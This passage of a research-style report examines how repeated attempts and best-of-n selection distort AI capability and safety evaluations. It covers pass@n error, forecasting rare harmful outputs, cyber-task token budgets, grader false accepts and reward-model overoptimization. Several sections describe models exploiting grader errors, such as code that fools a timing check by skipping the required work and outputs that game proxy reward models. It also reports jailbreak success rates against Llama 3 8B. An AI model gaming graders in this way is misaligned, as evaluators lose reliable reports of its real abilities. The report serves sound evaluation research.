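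Li and colleagues give an exact standard error, the typical size of the random error, for pass@n on one task. If h(c) is the estimate after c successes and P(c) is the probability of c successes at the true rate p, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{c=0}^{N} h(c)^2 P(c) - \left(1-(1-p)^n\right)^2}.$$

For a task with a 10% success rate and n = 10, this error is 48 percentage points with 10 runs, 29 with 20 runs and 19 with 40 runs. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making at least two to four times as many runs as n. That is sensible for a benchmark average, because averaging over 100 similar tasks with 20 runs each reduces the error from 29 points to about 3. But it is too few runs for a precise estimate on any single task, and a risk assessment may depend on a single dangerous task.

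### A Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting a range of plausible success rates instead of pass@n. Its Bayesian method starts from a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each success rate is before any runs, and updates it with the results. The default prior treats all rates as equally plausible, so after c successes in N runs, the estimated rate for a question is $(c+1)/(N+2)$. After 30 straight failures, the estimate is 3.1%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 9.2%. The method also handles partial credit, and it combines the questions into a mean and standard deviation for the benchmark without simulation.

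To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between the models' means by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}$, where σ and σ′ are the two standard deviations. A ratio of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the models are in the right order. They also suggest a simpler rule of declaring no winner while the two models' intervals overlap. This rule is stricter. If both models have the same standard deviation, their 95% intervals separate only when the ratio reaches about 2.8.

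They tested the method on 11 models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 runs per question. On one set, the ranking of the models settled into its final order after about 44 runs on average with their method and about 70 with pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8. On another, it settled after 27 runs with their method and 49 with the pass@n scores. On the remaining two sets, the pass@n rankings often did not reach the final order at all.

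This is good evidence that pass@n is an inefficient way to estimate the average. It is weaker evidence against pass@n itself, because the "final order" ranked models by their average score over all 80 runs. With the default prior, the Bayesian ranking is always identical to the ranking by average, so it was bound to match the final order once all 80 runs were included. Models with the same average can still differ widely on pass@n, and an evaluator worried about persistent attackers needs to see that difference.

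The choice of prior also matters much more for many attempts than for one. After 30 failures, the prior that treats all success rates as equally plausible predicts a 76% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. A beta prior with parameters 0.1 and 1, which gives a 50% chance that the success rate is below 0.1%, predicts only about 14%. The second prior is probably more realistic for tasks that models have never solved, but the 30 runs can't show which one is right.

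### The benchmark, or tasks like it?

An interval around a benchmark score can show the uncertainty in an estimate of either of two quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3) calls them *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. More runs per question can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes. They help much less with generalized accuracy, because a different selection of questions could have been easier or harder.

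For example, suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks from a large pool in which the five success chances from the earlier example are equally common. With one run per task, the standard error is 3.0 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.6 for generalized accuracy. With ten runs per task, the error falls to 0.9 points for benchmark accuracy but only to 3.6 for generalized accuracy. Beyond ten runs, money is better spent on new tasks than on more runs.

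*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same distinction for pass@n. In this pool, the estimate of pass@10 for tasks in general would have a standard error of 4.3 points even with unlimited runs. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the tasks in a benchmark often resemble one another. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that tasks in the same application share menus and navigation steps, so an agent that fails at one is likely to fail at others. A hundred tasks in five applications therefore provide less information than a hundred unrelated tasks.

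Keller and colleagues used 22 AI models and three benchmarks to test a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which matters for pass@n. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, describes two sets of questions on which the models averaged about 83%. One set was about reading small tables, and the other was about whether arguments were logically valid. Answers to each logic question varied more from run to run, while the table questions differed more from one another. Extra attempts would therefore help more on the logic questions, but that gain would mean little because each question has only two possible answers,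 and random guessing would produce at least one right answer in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

### Beyond the number of runs

Suppose an evaluator makes 16 runs at each task and wants to know pass@1000. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the data generally can't determine it, even with an unlimited number of tasks. With 16 runs per task, the evaluator can estimate the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^{16}$ over the tasks. But pass@1000 depends on powers up to $p^{1000}$, and different spreads of difficulty can have the same first 16 averages but different higher ones. The two models with a 30% average in the first section are the simplest case, since one run per task can't distinguish them.

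Singh and Singh measured the uncertainty of estimates from few attempts, using data from Brown and colleagues, who had made 10,000 attempts per problem. With only 16 attempts per problem, the estimated share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would have been uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst.

To get a single forecast, an evaluator therefore has to assume something about the spread of difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the hardest tasks matter so much. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But the hardest tasks often make the average over a benchmark fall much more slowly, as a power law. The share of tasks still unsolved after $n$ attempts is then roughly proportional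 to $n^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. If $b$ is 0.3, halving that share takes ten times as many attempts.

The two patterns are consistent because easy tasks are solved early and hard ones remain. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after n attempts is $1/(n+1)$, or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this share follows a power law with exponent b when the density of tasks with success chance p is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near p = 0. Attempts to get Meta's Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests were an exception. The share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law, because every request in the test worked within the permitted number of tries, so no group of very hard ones was left.

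Their forecasting method fits a smooth distribution to the success rates of individual tasks, including the number of tasks with no success, and calculates pass@n from that distribution. On artificial data with a known power law, its error in estimating b was about a tenth of that of the usual method, which fits a line to the measured pass@n values.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits a distribution, and adds a way to choose how many runs each task gets. The best number of runs for a task with success rate p is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2n-1}}$, which is highest at p = 1/(2n), or 0.5% for pass@100. Easy tasks need few runs because the model will almost certainly solve them within 100 attempts. The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so the method gradually adds runs to the tasks that look hardest.

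These methods make good use of limited data, but their forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the assumed distribution. If some tasks are impossible for the model, pass@n levels off below 100%, and a power law fitted to the early part of the curve will not predict this. A forecast of pass@1000 from 16 runs should therefore include the range of estimates that other plausible distributions would give.

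### Forecasting rare behaviour in ordinary use

Developers face a similar problem in estimating rare harm from ordinary use, where users send millions of different requests instead of retrying one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how risky the riskiest request in a much larger deployment will be. For each test request, it estimates the probability p that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. Even for a request that the model nearly always refuses, p is above zero, so a test with no harmful responses still contains information.

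Jones and colleagues then convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to those ten points and extend it to estimate the score that about one in n requests would exceed. For instance, they can use a test of 1,000 requests to estimate the worst in 100,000.

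They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%. Underestimates matter most here because they would lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

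Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling any answers. Counting every useful answer instead requires hundreds of samples per request. In a smaller experiment that counted useful answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

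The deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of requests remain unchecked. The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. That may hold for ordinary customers, but attackers change their requests when they learn what works.

### Splitting a hard task into steps

When a model never completes a long task, an evaluator can measure its success at each step. A Google DeepMind team led by Mary Phuong proposed two methods for this in 2024. The first divides the task into milestones and multiplies their success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. If a task has two stages and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 full runs will produce no successes. With 100 tries at each stage, the model will almost always succeed at both stages at least once. The estimate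 can be too low if the model could also reach the goal by a route that skips a milestone.

The second method, *expert best-of-N*, helps the model past steps where it gets stuck. The model proposes several next actions, the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model gave them, and a human expert picks the first that looks useful. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimated success chance by $1/(i(i+1))$, so the factor is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

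The estimate halves even at a step where the model's first proposal is right. A model whose first proposal is right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although it would succeed almost every time without help. Adding trivial steps to the task lowers the estimate further. The estimate can serve as a rough measure of how much help the model needed, but evaluators shouldn't read it as a probability of success or use it as an upper limit on risk.

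### More attempts or longer ones?

A fixed budget can be used for many short attempts or a few long ones. If p(b) is the chance that one attempt with budget b succeeds, splitting a total budget B into k equal attempts gives a $1-(1-p(B/k))^k$ chance of at least one success. When success is rare, splitting improves the chance if p(B/k) is greater than p(B)/k. It reduces the chance on tasks that need a long run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the 32-step attack on "The Last Ones" until it had at least 30 million tokens, so ten attempts with 10 million each would probably all have failed.

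*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison, made at AISI with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The five benchmarks cover medical conversations (HealthBench), expert-knowledge questions (Humanity's Last Exam), command-line work (TerminalBench), software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) and advanced mathematics (FrontierMath).

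| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | At least one success in ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
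| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Splitting helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only writes an answer. On the other three, where it works with tools and builds on earlier steps, ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budgets. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although that test had only twelve problems. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found that the agents of the time did better with many short attempts on its RE-Bench research-engineering tasks. The advantage of splitting seems to shrink as models get better at using a long run.

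The "one long run" figures are also a kind of many-attempt score, because the model could submit up to 999 answers within a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An actor who can't check answers would gain less from either way of using the budget.

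Models solve more cyber tasks when given longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the higher limit cost around $10 on average. A later AISI analysis measured task length by the time a skilled person would need. It estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

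An average over tasks can't show whether a larger token budget is better used for one long run or many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 short attempts. If every task has a 5% chance of success per short attempt, at least one of the 25 succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long run. If the model instead solves the same 5% of tasks in every short run and never solves the others, 25 attempts still solve only 5%.

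To choose how long each attempt should be, the evaluator can make several long runs at each task and record when each success comes. From those records, AISI calculates the expected number of tokens used per success at different cut-off points. This number is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and climbs again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The cut-off with the lowest number is a sensible length for each attempt, and the rest of the budget can go to repeats.

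## Why does picking the highest-scoring answer overstate its quality?

A model that guesses at random can get a high pass@n with enough attempts. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, but without the answer key, a random pick from the ten is right only 25% of the time.

Unlike an answer key, most graders make mistakes, and the more attempts a grader ranks, the more likely it is to score at least one of them far too high.

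### When the grader passes some wrong answers

Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and the grader passes wrong answers at a false accept rate of f. Assume that the grader accepts every right answer and that the attempts are independent. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability $p$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

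$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the proportion that are right stays the same.

With p = 1% and f = 2%, the share is 34%. The table shows the results when an evaluator makes n attempts and keeps the first one the grader accepts.

| Attempts | Grader reports a success | A right answer exists | First accepted answer is right |
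|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 34% |

With 100 attempts, selection raises the chance of ending up with a right answer from 1% to 32%, a quality gain of 31 points. But the success rate measured by the grader rises from 3% to 95%, a selection gain of 92 points, so about two thirds of the apparent improvement is false.

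The effect of a 2% false accept rate depends on how hard the task is. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f, which is 50 here. On a task that the model solves half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 50:1, and 98% of accepted answers are right. On the 1% task, the odds go from 1:99 to 50:99, so an accepted answer is still more likely to be wrong.

Extra attempts also add the most passes on hard tasks. With the same grader and 100 attempts at each of the five tasks from the earlier example, the grader would accept at least one answer on 96% of tasks on average. At least one answer would be right on 73%, and the first accepted answer would be right on 63%. Most of the gap between 96% and 63% comes from the two hardest tasks, which have success chances of 1% and zero.

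Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula that also covers graders that reject some right answers. If the grader accepts a share τ of right answers, let $a = \tau p$ be the chance that an attempt is right and accepted, and $s = \tau p + (1-p)f$ the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with a right answer after n attempts is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

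The second factor, the chance that the grader accepts at least one answer, approaches 1 as n grows, so the first factor is the ceiling on the success rate. If the grader in the example rejected a fifth of right answers, the ceiling would fall from 34% to 29%. Iyengar also proves that false accepts reduce the success rate by at most n times f, so they do little harm when n is small. In the example, they lower it by less than one percentage point at ten attempts.

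*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a related method that keeps drawing attempts until the grader accepts one. This takes 1/s attempts on average, or about 34 in the example. The paper's result implies that the improvement over a single attempt is $p(1-p)J/s$, where J is *Youden's index*, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. If the grader accepts both equally often, J is zero and drawing more attempts gains nothing.

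### When the grader gives a score

Many graders rate answers on a scale, and each score combines the answer's real quality, the grader's lasting bias towards that answer, and random noise. An AI judge with a lasting bias towards confident prose will overrate a confident wrong answer every time it scores it, whereas the noise changes each time.

Suppose the three parts are independent and normally distributed across attempts, with variances of 9 for quality, 9 for bias and 7 for noise. The scores then have a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 attempts scores 8.8 points above average.

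When independent, normally distributed parts add up to a total, each part contributes to the total's deviation from the average in proportion to its variance. Quality has 9/25 of the variance, so it accounts for 36% of the winner's lead, or 3.2 points. Bias accounts for another 36%, and noise for 28%. Rescoring the answer with the same grader changes the noise but not the bias, so the answer keeps 72% of its lead, or 6.4 points. An independent, accurate grader would find only the 3.2 points that come from quality.

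| Attempts | Lead by the original score | Lead by a fresh score from the same grader | Lead by an independent accurate grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 11.7 | 5.8 |

In this model, more attempts always lead to a better answer on average, but they also increase the overstatement, from 3.3 points with 4 attempts to 10.4 with 1,000.

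The fall from 8.8 to 3.2 is an example of *regression to the mean*. Students with the highest marks on one test tend to do less well on the next, because some of them were lucky the first time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) connects this to the breeder's equation from genetics. A breeder who keeps only the tallest plants gets offspring that are taller than average, but by less than their parents, because only the heritable part of the height carries over. The offspring's lead over the average equals the parents' lead times the heritable share of the variance. The 36% here corresponds to that heritable share.

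*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. A company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, because an overestimated project is more likely to be chosen. If three projects are all worth nothing and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

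Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to shrink each estimate toward the average before comparing them. In the example with 16 attempts, an evaluator would multiply the winner's lead by 0.36 and report a lead of 3.2 points instead of 8.8. This requires knowing the three variances. An evaluator can estimate the noise by scoring the same answers several times, but separating bias from quality requires another measure of quality.

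Collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove a lasting bias either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with no noise, in which the analyst chooses a treatment using one set of data and estimates its effect using another. The statistical model is accurate overall because it predicts the outcomes of most treatments well, but the treatment it ranks first has a predicted outcome close to the best possible and a real outcome of zero.

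A bias that applies equally to every attempt at a task inflates the average and the best score by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the selection gain. If a grader gives every answer to one question five points too many, both scores rise by five and the ranking of the answers stays the same.

Selection can also happen with a single candidate, if people report its result only when it looks good. Hu and Tang study AI systems that propose changes to their own instructions and keep a change when it scores better than the current version. A change that makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error still appears to be an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half a standard deviation.

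The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, so comparisons between systems can favor whichever one had more. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two systems with the same true performance but different numbers of candidates. Scoring the winner on the same data used to choose it overstated performance by 1.5 percentage points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. Across six such pairings, the system with more candidates scored higher 71% to 88% of the time.

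### When grading errors repeat

A second grader helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. In the pass-or-fail example, suppose an answer must pass two graders, each of which accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.04% of wrong answers pass both, and 96% of the answers that pass both are right. If the second grader accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepts, that share is 50%. If both make exactly the same mistakes, it stays at 34%.

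The same applies to scores on a scale. If two graders have biases of equal size with a correlation of 0.5, the second grader would score the first grader's top pick from 16 attempts 4.8 points above average. That is closer to the truth than the first grader's 8.8, but still 1.6 points too high.

Adding judges and taking a majority vote can make the problem worse. In Iyengar's model, each answer has its own chance of convincing a judge. As the number of judges grows, the majority accepts nearly every answer whose chance is above one half, including wrong ones.

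In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are right. Of the right answers, 90% convince every judge and the rest convince none. Of the wrong answers, 60% each have a 75% chance of convincing any given judge, and the rest have a 5% chance. With one judge, 56% of accepted answers are right. With a very large panel, only 50% are right, because the panel accepts all of the convincing wrong answers, while a single judge rejects about a quarter of them.

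The panel helps if right answers benefit more from voting than wrong ones do. If every right answer instead convinces a judge 60% of the time, a large panel accepts all of them, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 46% to 53%. Voting lowers that share when it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. Wrong answers can win over most judges in practice too. On one set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

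How errors are spread across tasks also matters. An average false accept rate of 2% could mean that the grader passes 2% of wrong answers on every task, or that it passes every wrong answer on the 2% of tasks with broken tests and none on the others. If the model has a 1% chance of success on every task and makes 100 attempts at each, the two cases compare as follows.

| Where the false accepts occur | Grader reports a success | First accepted answer is right |
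|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all tasks | 95% | 32% |
| All on 2% of tasks | 64% | 62% |

Repeated attempts inflate the score much less when false accepts are confined to broken tasks, because extra attempts can't produce false accepts on the other tasks. So the average false accept rate alone isn't enough to calculate how misleading a many-attempt score will be.

### When extreme errors are common

In the normal model, a fixed share of the winner's lead is real, because very large errors are extremely rare. A normally distributed error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 cases and six standard deviations about once in a billion. The chance of a *heavy-tailed* error falls much more slowly as its size grows. Doubling the size might make the error only four times rarer.

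In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how much this matters. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. They treat a score as quality plus an independent error and examine how average quality changes when someone keeps only answers that score above a threshold. Best-of-n works like a threshold that rises with n, so the same limits apply.

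If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the average quality of answers above the score threshold falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises, even though their scores keep growing. If the error has light enough tails, as normally distributed error does, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers grows without limit.

If scoring errors are light-tailed, an answer with an extreme score most likely has both high quality and a large error in its favor, but if they are heavy-tailed, it most likely has ordinary quality and an enormous error.

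A bug can have a similar effect. Suppose the grader with variances of 9, 9 and 7 misreads one answer in 1,000 and records a random number in the thousands. If a batch contains at least one misread answer, the winner is a misread answer of average quality. As the number of attempts grows, the recorded best score keeps rising, but the average quality gain goes from 3.1 points with 16 attempts to 4.1 with 100, then falls to 2.1 with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

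Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models had heavy-tailed scores. On text written by a language model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with very high rewards found only modest rewards, though it covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. These results suggest that the reward models' errors are light-tailed, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of grader, such as a timing program that records an enormous speed-up when the code skips the required computation.

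Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The grader makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and none on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all answers that score above a high enough threshold are middling ones that the grader overrated, so their average quality can't be more than one standard deviation above the mean. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence is common in practice and may explain why quality has fallen under strong selection in experiments with reward models.

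A maximum score prevents enormous errors, but top scores can still be unreliable. Iyengar proves that as n grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is right approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest possible score. Suppose a judge scoring out of 10 gives 1% of attempts a 10, and half of those are right. It gives 19% of attempts a 9, and 80% of those are right. Only 10% of the remaining attempts are right. Picking the top score gives a right answer 70% of the time with ten attempts, 61% with 100 and 50% with 1,000. The result gets worse because more attempts make it more likely that at least one scores a 10, and 10s are right less often than 9s.

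### How hard does selection push?

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how much it changes the distribution of answers. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes it, and then average over the selected answers. A common formula for best-of-n is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

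We can derive the formula by ranking all possible answers by score from 0 to 1, assuming no ties. A single attempt's rank u is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The best of n attempts has a rank at or below u with probability $u^n$, so selection multiplies the likelihood of an answer at rank u by $nu^{n-1}$. The logarithm of that factor is $\log n + (n-1)\log u$. Among selected answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so the logarithm of the factor averages $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is the formula.

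With natural logarithms, the result is 1.8 for 16 attempts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Multiplying the number of attempts by ten adds at most about 2.3. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the highest score and the average grows roughly as the square root of this measure, so each extra attempt adds less.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their simplest example is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Selection can at most double the chance of the better answer, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of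 the most likely answer. It is therefore accurate for long texts, where the model almost never writes the same answer twice, but poor for short answers.

The formula also overestimates the KL divergence for a pass-or-fail grader that picks at random among accepted answers. With the grader from the first example, the formula gives 3.6 at 100 attempts, but the true value is 3.2 and can never exceed 3.5. Once at least one attempt is almost certain to be accepted, further attempts barely change which answers are chosen, which is also why the share of right answers levels off at 34%.

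The KL divergence measures only how strongly the score shapes the choice. With 16 attempts, it is 1.8 whether the score is accurate or random. When quality has a standard deviation of 3, the quality gain is 5.3 points with an accurate score, 3.2 with the grader whose variances are 9, 9 and 7, and zero with random scores.

### When selection does find better answers

Selection works when the grader's errors are small compared with the real differences in quality between attempts. In the normal model, the quality gain equals the gain from a perfect grader times the correlation between score and quality. That correlation is 0.6 in the example, so the gain is 3.2 points instead of 5.3. If the standard deviation of quality were 6 instead of 3 and the grader's errors stayed the same, the highest-scoring of 16 attempts would be expected to score 12.7 points above the average and be 8.8 points better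 in quality.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options whose true values are increasingly far apart, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Distance between true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

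When the options differ by three times the typical error, the best one usually scores highest, and its score is close to its true value. These figures replace smaller ones in the original paper, which reported an overestimate of only 0.22 at a distance of 1 because of a simulation error.

Selecting the best answer depends on telling apart attempts at the same task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector picks the 0.90 answer. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74. That judge's scores could still agree well with the true ratings over a whole benchmark if they are higher on tasks the model handled well.

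For instance, adding differences between tasks with a variance of 75 to the earlier example raises the correlation between score and quality over the whole benchmark from 0.6 to 0.92, but the grader is no better at choosing among attempts at any one task. A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that best-of-n will work. A judge whose scores are all too high can still be an excellent selector if it ranks the answers to each task correctly.

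There also has to be a good answer among the attempts. If a model has no chance of solving a task and the grader has a 2% false accept rate, the grader will accept at least one wrong answer in 87% of batches of 100 attempts. A stricter grader would reduce these false successes, but getting a right answer requires a model, or a set of tools and prompts, that can sometimes produce one.

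## How large is the overstatement in experiments?

Measuring how far selection overstates quality takes two graders. One picks an answer from n attempts, and a better one, which had no part in the choice, scores it. For the better grader, researchers have used larger reward models, answer keys, stricter tests and people. The results are often worse than the normal model of the last section predicts. In that model, more attempts always improve the chosen answer a little, but in several experiments they eventually made it worse.

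### Small reward models, judged by a large one

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They defined this "gold" model's scores as the true quality. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. A GPT-3-series language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored it.

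As n grew, the gold score of the chosen answer rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where R is the gain in gold score over an average answer and d is the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of selection strength from the last section. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the chosen answer is worse than a random one.

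Because d grows very slowly with n, the downturn is gradual. If a proxy's peak were at 100 attempts, the curve would give 86% of the maximum gain at ten attempts, 92% at 1,000 and 56% at 60,000, and the gain would reach zero only at about five million. Overshooting the best n by a factor of ten therefore reduces quality only slightly. But the proxy's score keeps rising roughly in line with d, so the overstatement grows even where quality hardly changes.

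Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 attempts, then tested it in an experiment with up to 60,000. The formula held, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to results they had already seen. They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

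Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell less under strong selection. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. Answers from a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than those from a 1.2-billion-parameter model because they were better to begin with, but the proxy overstated both by nearly the same amount. This suggests that the overstatement depends more on the grader than on the model under test, though results from two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

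These results date from 2022 and come from models that are very weak by current standards. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that people would catch. The gap between a proxy and human judgment could therefore be larger than what Gao and colleagues measured.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 to see how much the proxy's training data limits the gain from selection. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the gold score at the best n.

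This peak grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If it were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The same pattern appeared with added noise that changed a third of the labels. The exact shape is less certain, because $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse in every setting.

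Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. However the selector uses its comparisons, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence that selection may use and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More attempts raise K, but once K passes the other term, the limit depends only on the data. A grader trained on a fixed set of comparisons can therefore support only so much selection, and further attempts mostly exploit its errors.

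### Against an answer key

On tasks with known answers, the answer key can serve as the better grader. In the tests on mathematics problems by Brown and colleagues, described in the first section, going beyond 100 attempts barely improved the accuracy of the answers the selectors chose.

A selector's choices can also get worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had the small open model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 answers per question on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics). They used an open reward model, OASST, to pick one answer per question and scored that answer against the answer key.

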